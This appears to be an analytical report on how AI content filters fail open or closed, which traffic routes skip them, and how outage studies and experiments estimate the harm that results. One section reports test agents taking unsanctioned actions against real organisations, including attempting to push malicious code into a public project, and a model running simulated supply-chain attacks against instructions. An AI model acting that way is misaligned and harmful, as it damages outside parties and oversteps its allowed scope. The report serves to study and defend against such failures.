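Amazon's Bedrock service has an equivalent mode, which a developer turns on with one parameter in a request. Bedrock sends text immediately, scans it in the background and blocks the rest of the answer once it finds something inappropriate. Amazon gives no figure for how much text may go out before the block. The mode also can't mask sensitive information such as names or card numbers, since Bedrock has already sent the text.

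An asynchronous filter can cut off a long answer partway through, but a user may read all of a short one before the filter finishes checking it. An outage would therefore add little harmful output in short answers, which the filter rarely stopped in time, and more in long ones, which it could no longer cut off.

Neither company's streaming guide describes what happens if the filter fails halfway through an asynchronous answer. Under Microsoft's general rule, the answer would presumably continue. But Microsoft also regularly tells the application how much text the filter has checked. A developer could write a check that pauses the display when the filter falls more than 1,000 characters behind, but would have to add it to the application themselves.

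### Routes that no filter covers

A filter can work perfectly and still miss traffic that never reaches it. Like other silent failures, this can continue until someone notices it.

Product documentation lists many such routes:

- At Microsoft, the filters don't cover audio models such as Whisper, which turns speech into text. The guardrails also don't apply to agents that customers build outside Foundry's own agent service.
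- Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*, from June 2026, adds a case that depends on the programming interface. For certain models that Microsoft hosts on demand, filtering is on by default, but only if the customer calls the model through one particular interface. With any other, the customer has to add the filter separately.
- In MuleSoft's gateway, the policy for Amazon's guardrails never checks streamed answers.
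- In API7's gateway, no filter screens uploaded or downloaded files. Nor does any output filter deliberately check the reasoning that some models write before their answer.

The MuleSoft exception affects most chat services, because they stream their answers. The retailer could turn on response moderation, set the gateway to fail closed and believe that it had a strict output filter, while every streamed answer passed unchecked. The fail-closed setting wouldn't help, because the gateway never submits those answers for checking. API7 describes a similar gap for files, which aren't screened even by a strict filter attached to the whole environment. The record of a file transfer doesn't show that the check is missing.

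Settings can also leave a filter with little effect. Google's command for turning on project-wide screening starts Model Armor in a mode that inspects traffic but blocks nothing. Until someone changes the mode, the retailer may think it is filtering traffic when it is only monitoring it.

Microsoft's severity levels can lead to a different mistake. In its June 2026 overview, Microsoft describes the "High" level as the most restrictive, but also explains that it flags only the most severe content. An engineer who relied on the label would choose the setting that lets the most content through.

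An agent and its underlying model may each have a guardrail. On Microsoft's platform, the agent's guardrail completely replaces the model's, so strict rules on the model don't apply to an agent with looser ones. An agent with no assigned guardrail should inherit the model's.

In *Azure AI Foundry (Classic) Content Filters not working*, however, one user (Klymok, 2025) reported attaching a filter to a GPT-4.1 model and testing every harm category through an agent that used it, without the filter ever blocking anything. A moderator from Microsoft's external staff replied that the older version of the platform might not be applying the filter to requests made through an agent, and that the company was checking with its product team. The moderator did not report reproducing the fault, and the newer platform may behave differently. The exchange suggests that a correctly configured filter can still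 have no effect on requests made through an agent.

### Failover to a backup model

Failover, the automatic switch to a backup, can cause requests to skip a filter. In API7's AISIX gateway, a customer can attach a filter to a particular model, and can also group several models and let the gateway choose among them. When an application sends a request to the group, the gateway skips filters attached to individual models and runs only those attached to the group or to something wider, such as the whole environment.

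Suppose the retailer has attached its filter to its main model. After an outage, an engineer tries to make the assistant more reliable by putting that model in a group with a backup and pointing the assistant at the group. The filter then stops running, even while the main model is healthy and answers every question. Attaching the filter to the group would prevent this, but the engineer has to know to do this.

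The effect of switching to a backup depends on where the backup runs. Microsoft's customers assign filter settings to each deployment, or copy of a model, that they set up. A backup deployment that nobody has customised still has Microsoft's default filter, so the retailer would lose its stricter settings or its blocklist but not all screening. If the backup runs at another company, Microsoft's filter no longer applies, and the retailer depends on whatever filter that company uses. On Google's platform, as described above, the choice of region can determine whether a request returns an error or an unscreened answer.

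A single filter applied at the gateway to every model's traffic would avoid most of these differences, but all the models would then depend on that filter.

### From the documented default to the actual risk

Documentation describes how a company intends its product to behave. If a company says its filter fails open, that is fairly good evidence that it does, because companies have little reason to advertise a weakness that doesn't exist. A promise to block messages when the filter fails is weaker evidence, since the gateway may have a bug or the traffic may take another route. The retailer could test the promise by pointing its gateway at a filter address that doesn't exist and sending a harmless message to see whether it is blocked.

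None of these companies gives a failure rate, though Google comes closest with "occasionally." The retailer can therefore fill in o but not u, the share of requests that reach a failed filter. Without u, it can't tell whether Microsoft's choice to let answers through would add almost nothing to the retailer's yearly total or double it.

Defaults also change, as API7's did, so a description is only as good as its date. The table gives the date for each product.

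| Product and date of documentation | Default when the filter gives no verdict | Can the customer change it? | How the lapse shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI (Microsoft, April 2026) | Lets the answer through | No setting described, but the application can discard marked answers | Status 200 with an error object |
| Model Armor on the Agent Platform (Google Cloud, October 2026) | Continues unscreened in three conditions; reports quota and permission errors in blocking mode | No setting described | No marker described |
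| Guardrail for customer-service agents (Google Cloud, June 2026) | Blocks | Yes | No marker described |
| Bedrock guardrails with streaming (AWS, January 2026) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Gateway policy for Bedrock guardrails (MuleSoft, September 2026) | Blocks | Yes | Status 503 when it blocks; no marker described when it fails open |
| AISIX gateway (API7, 2026) | Blocks | Yes, separately for prompts and answers with outside filters | Status 422 when it blocks; a logged reason and a running count when it fails open |

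## How often AI services fail, and whether anyone notices

The retailer still needs to know how often its filter will fail. The main studies of failures in AI services don't measure this, but they record which failures are common, how long they last and who discovers them. One also counts malfunctions of content filters.

### Content filters in Microsoft's incident records

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, examined Microsoft's incident records for services such as Azure OpenAI from June 2020 to February 2024. They took general statistics from hundreds of thousands of incidents, but classified symptoms and causes by hand from a much smaller set, limited to high-severity incidents with a detailed explanation of the cause. The results are given only as percentages because Microsoft's policy is to withhold the actual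 numbers.

A malfunctioning content filter was the main symptom in 3.8% of the serious incidents, and bugs in the filter's code caused 2.2% of the serious incidents. Each incident has one main symptom and one cause, so at least four in ten of the filter malfunctions were caused by something other than bugs in the filter's code. Other causes of incidents in the study include faulty hardware, wrong settings and operators' mistakes, such as using expired credentials.

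The retailer can't use 3.8% as its u, the share of requests that go unscreened, because 3.8% is a share of incidents, and an incident may last minutes or days. The figure also covers both filters that let harmful text through and filters that blocked valid text, which Chen and colleagues put in the same category. If a company had 50 serious incidents a year in these proportions, about two would involve the filter, and in one or both the filter might have blocked valid text.

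The figure could also be too low. When an incident had several symptoms, the researchers recorded only the most prominent one. If a network fault slowed the whole service and also stopped the filter, they would probably have counted it as degraded performance, which makes up 49.8% of the incidents. A lapse that affected a single customer would rarely count as high-severity.

People rather than automated monitoring reported 38.3% of the incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in its other cloud services. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to how new the services were, since 45.9% were still in development or preview, and partly to monitoring tools that Microsoft had adapted from other kinds of software. Users often had to report bad output themselves. The incidents people reported also took longer to resolve than those automated monitoring caught.

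The paper reproduces one automated alarm, which goes off when more than 4% of a service's calls fail within an hour. If the retailer applied this rule to its filter calls, the alarm would not go off for a complete two-minute outage or for a year-long fault that made 3% of calls fail. With a gateway that fails open and a filter with 95% recall, the year-long fault would raise the retailer's harmful outputs from 50 to nearly 80. A lower threshold would detect that fault but would also produce more false alarms, which already made up 11% of the incidents that Microsoft's automated monitoring reported for these services.

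### Incidents that affect one endpoint

In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) used similar records to analyse all 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 on a Microsoft platform that runs language, vision and speech models. Five engineers sorted the incidents by cause. When engineers relabelled 31 of them as a check, about 90% of the labels matched.

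| Cause | Incidents | Share | Common forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine (the software that runs the model) | 94 | 60% | Timeouts, exhausted memory or processors, crashes |
| Infrastructure | 31 | 20% | Faulty deployment templates, bad machines |
| Model configuration | 25 | 16% | Wrong or missing request headers, invalid output |
| Operations | 6 | 4% | Problems during rollouts, badly set alerts |

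Engineers changed code or settings in 28% of the incidents, added capacity in 10%, restarted machines in 9% and redirected traffic in 4%. In 48% they only monitored the problem, often because it went away by itself.

Automated systems detected 74% of the incidents before a customer reported them. Even so, a quarter of the incidents in April took more than about 32 hours from onset to mitigation, and a quarter of those in May took more than about 49 hours. Assuming even traffic, a 32-hour fault that stopped a filter completely would affect almost 0.4% of a year's requests, compared with the 0.1% used in the retailer's calculation.

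The study has no category for safety filters and doesn't record whether a filter was working during any of the incidents. The platform runs models that classify text as well as models that generate it, so some of the incidents may have involved a filter without the data showing it.

Ranganathan and colleagues found that 150 of the 156 incidents affected only one endpoint, the address at which the platform offers a model. They take this as a sign that the platform contains its failures well. But if the retailer's model and filter had separate endpoints on such a platform, most incidents that stopped the filter would leave the model running, causing a partial outage. Containment does help a service with two filters on separate endpoints, because a single fault will rarely stop both. The six wider incidents give a very rough idea of how common shared faults are, but the study doesn't list which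 endpoints failed together.

All 156 incidents came with an error code, and in 74% of them it was 500, a general server error. The data therefore include no case where the service reported success while something was wrong. Such cases may not have happened on the platform, or engineers may not have recognised them as incidents.

### Reports from users and from cloud providers

The retailer could instead run an open model on its own machines, but would then have to run its own filter too. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, studied what goes wrong for people who do this. They started with 5,302 issues that users had posted on the official project pages of the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models before 23 April 2025. They searched for words such as "error" and "crash", reviewed the issues by hand in several rounds, and kept 705 failures.

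Crashes made up 61.1% of these failures and wrong output 33.9%. The rest were programs that hung or ran too slowly. Problems in the surrounding software and hardware, such as incompatible library versions, were the most common cause (45.7%), followed by users' configuration mistakes (25.4%).

Yu and colleagues have no category for filters and don't record whether users had one running. They recommend an independent check on a model's output and give Llama Guard 3 as an example. But Llama Guard is also an open language model, so the same kinds of fault can affect it. In one reported case, an updated tokenizer (the component that splits text into pieces for the model) no longer worked with the software that served the model, and the output was malformed. A filter with this fault might return a garbled verdict, which would count as a pass if the gateway blocks only when the verdict contains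 the word "unsafe".

The 705 failures can't provide a failure rate, because nobody knows how many installations ran without trouble. They also overrepresent faults that stop people from working. If a filter never starts but the model answers normally, the user has little reason to post about it.

Cloud providers also publish incident reports. *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports* (Chu, Ilager and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,087 of them from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, dating from 2016 to 2024, and tested whether language models could turn them into a database. The models extracted facts such as the affected service and the start and end times with 75% to 95% accuracy, depending on the provider.

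A researcher could use such a database to estimate how often partial outages occur by comparing the hours when a filter was down with the hours when the model was down, but only if the provider reported on its filter as a separate service. Chu and colleagues' data has no field for the state of a filter, and they could extract root causes only from Microsoft's reports.

One example report concerns Amazon's CloudWatch, which customers use to collect logs and raise alarms. It processed log data late in its Irish region for four hours and 14 minutes. A company that used those logs to watch for harmful output would have learned of any problem late, even though its chat assistant might have worked normally throughout.

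### Turning a failure rate into hours

Ranganathan and colleagues report the timeout rate for one customer, but not an availability figure for the whole platform. In February 2025, 2.72% of that customer's requests timed out. The rate was 0.47% in March, after engineers had changed how the platform keeps connections open during long requests.

A service that was completely down 2.72% of the time would be down for 238 hours a year. At 0.47%, it would be down for 41 hours. The timeouts were scattered among requests that succeeded, so the customer didn't lose the service for days at a time.

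If the gateway failed open, the retailer's harmful outputs would rise from 50 a year to about 54 if the filter failed on 0.47% of requests, and to about 76 if it failed on 2.72%. But a filter wouldn't necessarily time out at the same rate as this model. The customer's problem was with long requests, while a filter usually returns a short verdict, so it might time out less often. However, a gateway may wait only two or three seconds for that verdict, so a delay that users of the model would barely notice could cause a timeout.

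An availability figure for the whole service would not show how often its filter fails either. Ranganathan and colleagues calculate availability as the share of valid requests that succeed. When a filter is down and the gateway fails open, the user still gets an answer, so the request counts as a success. A service could therefore accurately report 99.53% availability for a year even if its filter never worked during that time.

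A service that fails closed is down whenever its filter is down, so its overall failure rate sets an upper limit on the filter's. If 0.47% of all requests failed for any reason, filter failures caused at most the equivalent of 41 hours of downtime a year, and probably much less, because the model and the network fail too.

### Failures that report success

*Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) divides gateway failures into loud and silent ones. Loud failures produce an error code, a crash or a rejected request, while silent ones return status 200 with the wrong content. A filter that fails open would usually fail silently, unless the gateway records that the filter gave no verdict and someone looks at the record.

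Their catalogue has five entries, and none concerns a filter. Two are silent:

- In the authors' own test system, simultaneous conversations shared one store of messages and overwrote each other. With five conversations at a time, the backup model nearly always received the right history. With 100, it did so only about 28% of the time, yet every request returned status 200.
- A gateway gave the same number to several tool calls that a model had made at once. The application then joined their instructions into one unreadable string, and the error appeared only at the next turn of the conversation.

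The loud entries include a fault in how a gateway counts a customer's requests in progress. When the model's provider returned an error, the gateway did not subtract the failed request from its count. The count eventually reached the limit, and the gateway then rejected every request from that customer, although none were running. Another is a slow call that holds up every other request in the gateway.

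The last type of failure that is easy to notice is a retry storm. Pandey and Singh ran 100 agents in parallel against a simulated model provider that briefly returned an error. All the agents waited for the same fixed interval and retried at the same moment, which exceeded the provider's rate limit. The provider rejected many of the requests, and the agents that sent them waited and retried together again. Eventually, 25% of the requests failed permanently. The usual remedy is for each agent to wait longer after every failure and add a random delay, so that the retries spread out.

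The 25% figure depends on the simulation's settings, including the number of agents and the rate limit, but the same mechanism would work between a gateway and a filter. If the retailer's gateway retries every failed filter call after exactly one second, the retries following a brief network fault at a busy time could use up the filter's quota. The filter would then reject calls long after the fault had ended, while the model, which has a separate quota, kept answering.

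### Are the worst failures silent?

Pandey and Singh's catalogue is weak evidence for their conclusion that silent failures are the most severe in this kind of software. Only two of its five entries are silent, and the paper does not measure the severity of any of them. Pandey and Singh considered rating severity separately but decided that it follows almost entirely from how hard a failure is to detect, which assumes their conclusion. The three other failures are also severe by most standards, since one locked a customer out until someone reset the counter by hand.

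The selection of cases is also narrow. The authors discovered two of the five with their own test system, which they had built to find lost conversation history. The other three come from the bug tracker of a single gateway, LiteLLM. The paper ends by calling for tools that continuously check the content of answers, and the authors have developed a benchmark that does something similar. They acknowledge the small sample and the bias towards their own discoveries.

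They also argue that silent failures are missing from bug trackers because nobody notices them. This is plausible, but the absence of such cases from the 156 Microsoft incidents could be because silent failures go unnoticed or because they are rare.

The more modest claim that silent failures last longer has better support. Suppose the retailer's filter crashes, an alarm goes off and engineers restore it in half an hour. In another month, a bad setting sends 2% of requests around the filter, and nobody notices for 30 days. If traffic is steady, the bad setting leaves as many requests unscreened as a complete outage of 14.4 hours, or almost 29 times as many as the crash. If the crash had taken two days to repair, it would have left more requests unscreened than the bad setting did.

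### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

In one well-documented case of slow detection, three infrastructure bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse between August and early September 2025, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that one bug sent some requests to the wrong servers, another put odd characters or broken code into answers, and the third made the system choose lower-quality responses too often. None of the bugs affected the screening of answers.

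According to Anthropic's status page, quoted in Willison (2025), one bug affected a small percentage of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model from 5 August to 4 September and became more frequent from 29 August. Another affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and the smaller Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. In its worst hour, on 31 August, a routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*.

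Users began to complain in early August. Anthropic says that it could not easily tell the first complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and that it began investigating in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent. By then the earliest bug had been active for about three weeks, and it lasted 30 days in total. Heavy demand did not cause any of the three bugs, so an alarm for overloaded servers would not have detected them.

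People noticed these bugs because they read Claude's answers and disliked them. A filter that had become slightly worse would get much less attention. A customer may complain when the filter blocks a harmless question, but one who asked for a poisonous gas recipe and got it will probably keep quiet. Complaints are therefore more likely to expose a filter that blocks too much than one that blocks too little. This may also affect the 3.8% in Microsoft's records, since people reported so many of those incidents.

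A company could track the number of blocked messages instead. The retailer's filter normally blocks 950 harmful outputs a year, or about 79 a month. If a routing error sent 16% of requests around the filter for a month, that month's count would fall to about 66. Chance alone moves a monthly count of this size up or down by about nine, so the drop would not look unusual. The drop would be easier to detect if the filter also blocked many harmless messages, because the monthly count would be much larger.

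### Code that handles errors

A filter timeout is a non-fatal error, because the gateway and the model keep running after the call fails. Programmers may rarely see the error-handling code run, since the filter usually responds.

There is good evidence from other software that serious failures often begin in error-handling code. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined 198 randomly selected, user-reported failures in five widely used systems that store and process data across many machines: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, MapReduce and Redis. It traced 92% of the catastrophic failures, defined as those that could take down a whole cluster of machines or corrupt data, to incorrect handling of non-fatal errors. The blogger Dan Luu, quoted in *Lessons Learned From Reading Postmortems*, puts the number of catastrophic failures at 48, so 92% is about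 44 cases.

Many of the mistakes were trivial. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, a 2015 summary of the study, describes error handlers that were empty or contained only a programmer's note such as "TODO". An empty handler around the retailer's filter call could make the gateway fail open by accident, because the program would ignore the error and send the message to the model.

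Microsoft's records include a similar case involving a model instead of a filter. The code discarded an error that occurred while engineers were deploying a model, and the invalid model kept serving requests. Chen and colleagues attribute 6.3% of their serious incidents to exception-handling bugs of this kind. That is far below the 92% reported by Yuan and colleagues, but the two studies count differently. Yuan and colleagues counted a catastrophic failure if the system had mishandled an error at any point leading up to it, while Chen and colleagues assigned each incident a single root cause, often whatever had triggered the error.

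The 92% is the share of catastrophes that involved a faulty error handler, not the share of error handlers that are faulty. The systems may contain thousands of handlers that work. The study is also more than ten years old and predates today's AI gateways. A gateway that mishandles a filter timeout wouldn't have met the study's definition of a catastrophe, because the gateway stays up and loses no data.

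The study's practical finding probably applies to AI services better than its percentages do. Yuan and colleagues judged that simple tests of error-handling code could have prevented most of the catastrophic failures, even if the testers didn't understand the system's design. They also wrote a program, Aspirator, that searches source code for common mistakes in error handlers, and it found 143 bugs and bad practices in nine systems. A similar search could find an empty handler around the retailer's filter call, but it would probably miss a handler deliberately written to let the message through.

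## Experiments with filters removed, impaired or slowed

Outage records show how often AI services fail, but not how many harmful answers get through when they do. Experiments can count those answers because researchers choose the prompts and check the replies. For the retailer, testing with the filter removed measures q, the share of requests that would yield harmful output without it, and repeating the test with the filter on measures r, its recall. Impairing the filter shows how far r can fall while the filter still runs, and timing it shows how many verdicts would arrive after the gateway times out.

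### Anthropic's classifiers, on and off

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) contains the most direct comparison. Anthropic trained input and output filters on examples that language models wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden topics, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It then sent Claude 3.5 Sonnet 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's rules.

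| | Without classifiers | With classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreaks | 86% | 4.4% |
| Additional refusals in real users' traffic | None | 0.38 percentage points |
| Additional computing cost | None | 23.7% |

The classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. If they failed and the gateway let everything through, an attack of this kind would be about 20 times as likely to succeed.

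The paper's instructions to graders set a fairly high bar for a harmful answer. Graders compare each answer with a list of topics that a full answer would cover, require it to cover a minimum number of them, and check whether it offers concrete steps, so an answer that merely sounds sinister shouldn't count.

The additional refusals are a small percentage of requests but far outnumber the harmful answers. At 0.38%, the retailer would refuse about 38,000 more requests a year to stop 950 harmful answers. Most customers who noticed an outage of such a filter would see it as an improvement, because fewer requests would be refused.

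The 2026 successor needs much less additional computation, about 1%, and refuses only 0.05% of production traffic. Cunningham and colleagues mostly compare it with earlier versions of the classifiers, using the number of serious weaknesses that hired attackers found per thousand attempts. They use the model without safeguards only to judge how detailed the answers are. The attackers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on many questions. None of the jailbreaks they found could get answers to all eight target questions with even half the detail that the unprotected model provides.

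That is good evidence that the newer filter works, but it doesn't give a new pair of rates to set beside 86% and 4.4%.

### From attack prompts to ordinary traffic

The 86% figure comes from Anthropic's test, in which every prompt was an attack and the set included techniques that already worked well against language models. The retailer's customers mostly want to know where their parcels are, so the share of harmful answers from its chat assistant during an outage should be lower.

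For the retailer's q to be one in 10,000, about one request in 8,600 would have to be an attack as effective as those in the test. If only one request in a million were such an attack, the assistant would produce 8.6 harmful answers a year with no filter.

The ratio between the two rates probably carries over to ordinary traffic better than the rates themselves, because it depends only on the filter's recall. But recall varies with the type of request. Filters catch undisguised harmful requests more easily, so the multiplier for those requests may be higher than 20. It would apply to a much lower starting rate, though, because the model's built-in refusals also work best on undisguised requests.

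The attack figures are more realistic if attackers learn of an outage and rush to exploit it, but even then the 86% applies only to their requests.

### Cyber tests with the classifiers switched off

In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published three sets of results from tests run without cyber classifiers, the filters developers use to block help with hacking. The models worked as agents, so the harmful output consisted of actions.

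In July, AISI gave agents a security challenge on a simulated network and left them connected to the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the five remaining models took none. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, and a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

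The test can't show that the missing filters caused the incident, because AISI describes no runs with the classifiers on. Readers could easily conclude that they did from Willison (2026), who introduces the incident as an evaluation of models "with the safety filters turned off". AISI names other contributing causes. The agents had open internet access, nobody had told them not to use it against outsiders, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge had no legitimate solution. The 10 runs were also not fully independent, since one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

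OpenAI (2026) confirms that AISI disabled the classifiers to measure the models' underlying capability, and says such configurations do not reflect ordinary deployment.

In the July incident, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned actions began. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI concluded that it needed monitoring designed to watch tests as they run, which could have flagged or blocked the actions sooner.

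AISI ran its follow-up, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), entirely in simulation. The testers again switched off GPT-6 Astra's cyber classifiers to see what the model attempts when nothing intervenes. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they trust. GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI regards simulation awareness as the main limitation, because the model may have behaved differently once it saw signs that its surroundings weren't real.

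The 29.2% and 6.3% rates come from two different models, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of turning a filter off. In the retailer's formula, 29.2% is an estimate of q for one unusual and demanding task, and r is missing. With OpenAI's classifiers on, the rate would be about 1.5% if they stopped 95% of these attacks and 14.6% if they stopped half. OpenAI designed the classifiers to block this behaviour, but their recall can't be inferred from that goal.

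Even so, based on the two rates, GPT-6 Astra would complete four to five times as many of these attacks as GPT-5.6 Sol if the same filter failed for the same length of time. A company that upgrades its model can therefore make a filter outage more dangerous without changing the filter, at least for tasks like this one.

In December, AISI published a test in which it asked the agents to break into a well-defended simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that the results don't reflect how the models perform with safeguards on.

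The median run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, with the classifiers off throughout. An infrastructure failure would rarely last that long. A half-hour outage would cover about 3% of a 15-hour attack, and the filter could interrupt the rest at many points. Tests without classifiers therefore overstate what a short outage would allow in long tasks. This does not apply in the same way to a chat assistant, because an answer takes only seconds and even a brief outage can cover the whole answer.

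### Harmless documents that change a verdict

Many assistants look up documents and add them to the prompt before the model answers, which is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The retailer's assistant might add the returns policy to a question about a refund. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the added documents interfere with a filter that reads them.

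The researchers collected 6,795 harmful questions from seven public test sets and searched Wikipedia for five passages related to each. They then ran five filters on every question, with and without the passages. Three were versions of Meta's Llama Guard, and two were general-purpose open models from OpenAI that the researchers instructed to act as filters.

The passages were harmless and the questions stayed the same, so the verdicts should not have changed. On average, the filters changed their verdict on 10.9% of the questions (range 3% to 24%). In 72% of these changes, a correct verdict became incorrect.

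The same models also served as output filters, judging 54,179 answers from eight language models. They changed 8.4% of their verdicts on average. The researchers checked 150 of these changes by hand and found that 64% made the verdict worse. The smaller OpenAI model was the second most stable input filter but the least stable output filter.

Some of the changed verdicts corrected earlier mistakes, so recall fell by less than the share of verdicts that changed. The share of harmful questions that the input filters missed rose by about 7.3 percentage points on average. The increase was largest for Llama Guard 4, where 24% of verdicts changed and 90% of those changes were for the worse, which works out to a net loss of about 19 points.

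If the recall of the retailer's filter fell by 7.3 points across all requests, from 95% to 87.7%, harmful outputs would rise from 50 to 123 a year. The complete outage in the earlier example, which affected 0.1% of requests, added only one.

Sending the filter fewer documents would not help much, because a single passage caused most of the effect. Passages chosen at random also changed verdicts, though usually fewer of them. The researchers tried giving the OpenAI models more time to reason and telling the filters to expect documents in the prompt, but both brought only marginal improvements.

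No server failed in this experiment and the filters kept returning results, but a configuration error could produce the same condition. For example, an update might make the retailer's gateway send the filter the full prompt with all its documents, instead of only the customer's question. The filter would then have lower recall, which neither failure setting addresses. Some services send the full prompt on purpose, so their filters have lower recall even without a fault.

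In the study's tests with eight or more passages, most prompts were too long for Llama Guard 2, so the researchers left it out. This is closer to an ordinary failure, because a live gateway that relied on this filter would have to shorten the text or continue without a verdict.

### Noise inside the model

In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, Shahani and Scheutz (2025) damaged models rather than filters by adding random noise to the numbers a model computes as it writes. They gave the models harmful instructions and used Llama Guard 2 to label the answers. Most of the models produced significantly more harmful answers with the noise added. The largest reported increase was 27%, which appears to mean percentage points.

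The experiment shows that corrupting a model's calculations can weaken its built-in refusals while the model keeps running. Unlike the other models, Qwen2.5 failed in a safer way, going straight from clear refusals to gibberish or no output as the noise increased.

For each model, the researchers chose a range of noise levels strong enough to change the results but weak enough to leave the text readable. A real hardware fault might corrupt a few numbers badly instead of all of them slightly, and might produce nonsense or a crash. One of Anthropic's bugs in 2025 put odd characters into Claude's answers, so an infrastructure bug can corrupt a model's output without stopping it. It is unknown whether such faults ever fall within the range that weakens refusals.

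The results are somewhat uncertain because Llama Guard 2, the judge, may mislabel text from a damaged model. It was one of the filters whose verdicts changed when She and colleagues added harmless text.

The paper also reports that reasoning survives noise fairly well, which would make a damaged model more dangerous because it could still give competent answers. The evidence is that a version of Llama 3.1 trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1 model solved four of 15 competition mathematics problems without noise, about as many with moderate noise, and fewer than two on average with more. But this model rarely refused even without noise, so the paper doesn't show a single model losing its refusals while keeping its reasoning.

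The results without noise may be the most useful for understanding filter outages. The DeepSeek-trained model gave harmful answers to 71% of the harmful instructions, up from 1% before that training, and Mistral 7B Instruct did so for 70%. If a filter failed open, users could receive about 71 times as many harmful answers to these prompts from the DeepSeek-trained model as from the original. The models are old and small by current standards, with at most 27 billion parameters. But companies still adapt open models with further training, and this example shows that such training can remove much of a model's own tendency to refuse, which is the protection left when a filter fails.

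### Verdicts that arrive too late

When a filter responds too slowly, a gateway that fails open stops waiting and proceeds without it. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* timed more than 20 filters and filter settings in 2025. Its authors work for Enkrypt AI, which sells filters and included its own products in the test.

The table shows some of the results for attack prompts. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful. The scores are for WildJailbreak, a public set of disguised harmful requests. The last column applies time limits from gateway makers' documentation. MuleSoft's default is five seconds, its high-availability sample uses three, and an API7 example uses two.

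| Filter | Average time | F1 | Time limits that the average exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enkrypt AI's hosted filter | 0.05 s | 0.843 | None |
| Microsoft's Azure filter | 0.07 s | 0.162 | None |
| Amazon's Bedrock filter | 0.20 s | 0.785 | None |
| Llama Guard | 0.96 s | 0.636 | None |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, simple instructions | 0.42 s | 0.778 | None |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, step-by-step reasoning | 1.86 s | 0.895 | None |
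| GPT-4o, simple instructions | 1.04 s | 0.819 | None |
| GPT-4o, step-by-step reasoning | 4.82 s | 0.897 | 2 s and 3 s |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, simple instructions | 2.20 s | 0.906 | 2 s |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, step-by-step reasoning | 8.59 s | 0.895 | 2 s, 3 s and 5 s |

A tight time limit can cancel out the benefit of a better filter. GPT-4o scored higher when it reasoned step by step, but it took more than four times as long. With a two-second limit, most of those verdicts would probably arrive too late. If the gateway fails open, the simple version would protect the retailer better because it usually finishes in time.

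The purpose-built filters' average response times are within all three limits, but their slowest responses may not be. Gemini's reasoning version averages 1.86 seconds, so a two-second limit would probably cut off many of its answers. If 2% of the retailer's filter calls ran past the limit and the gateway failed open, harmful outputs would rise from 50 to 69 a year.

That estimate assumes that harmful requests take no longer to check than others. If 4% of them timed out, the total would be 88. The comparison gives mixed evidence on that assumption. GPT-4o's reasoning version took about 12% longer on attack prompts than on mostly harmless ones, but Llama Guard was faster on the attacks.

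The low score for Microsoft's filter suggests that losing it would add little harm of this kind. The result deserves some caution because it comes from a competitor, Enkrypt AI, which also assembled two of the five attack sets. Most of the same people created a third. Enkrypt AI's hosted filter got a perfect score on one of the sets the company assembled. WildJailbreak came from other researchers, which is a reason to prefer it here.

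The retailer can't use F1 in place of recall in its calculation. A filter with an F1 score of 0.8 can catch 80% of harmful items with 80% of its alarms correct, or catch only 67% and never raise a false alarm. Losing the filter would multiply harmful output by five in the first case and by three in the second.

A newer comparison, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, measures recall separately. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ran it in partnership with NVIDIA, which has several models in the test, but says its analysis was independent. The filters classified 7,232 prompts from three public sets. Real people had sent 5,083 of these prompts to a chatbot, and roughly 7% of those 5,083 were toxic. The comparison did not test how well the filters judge answers.

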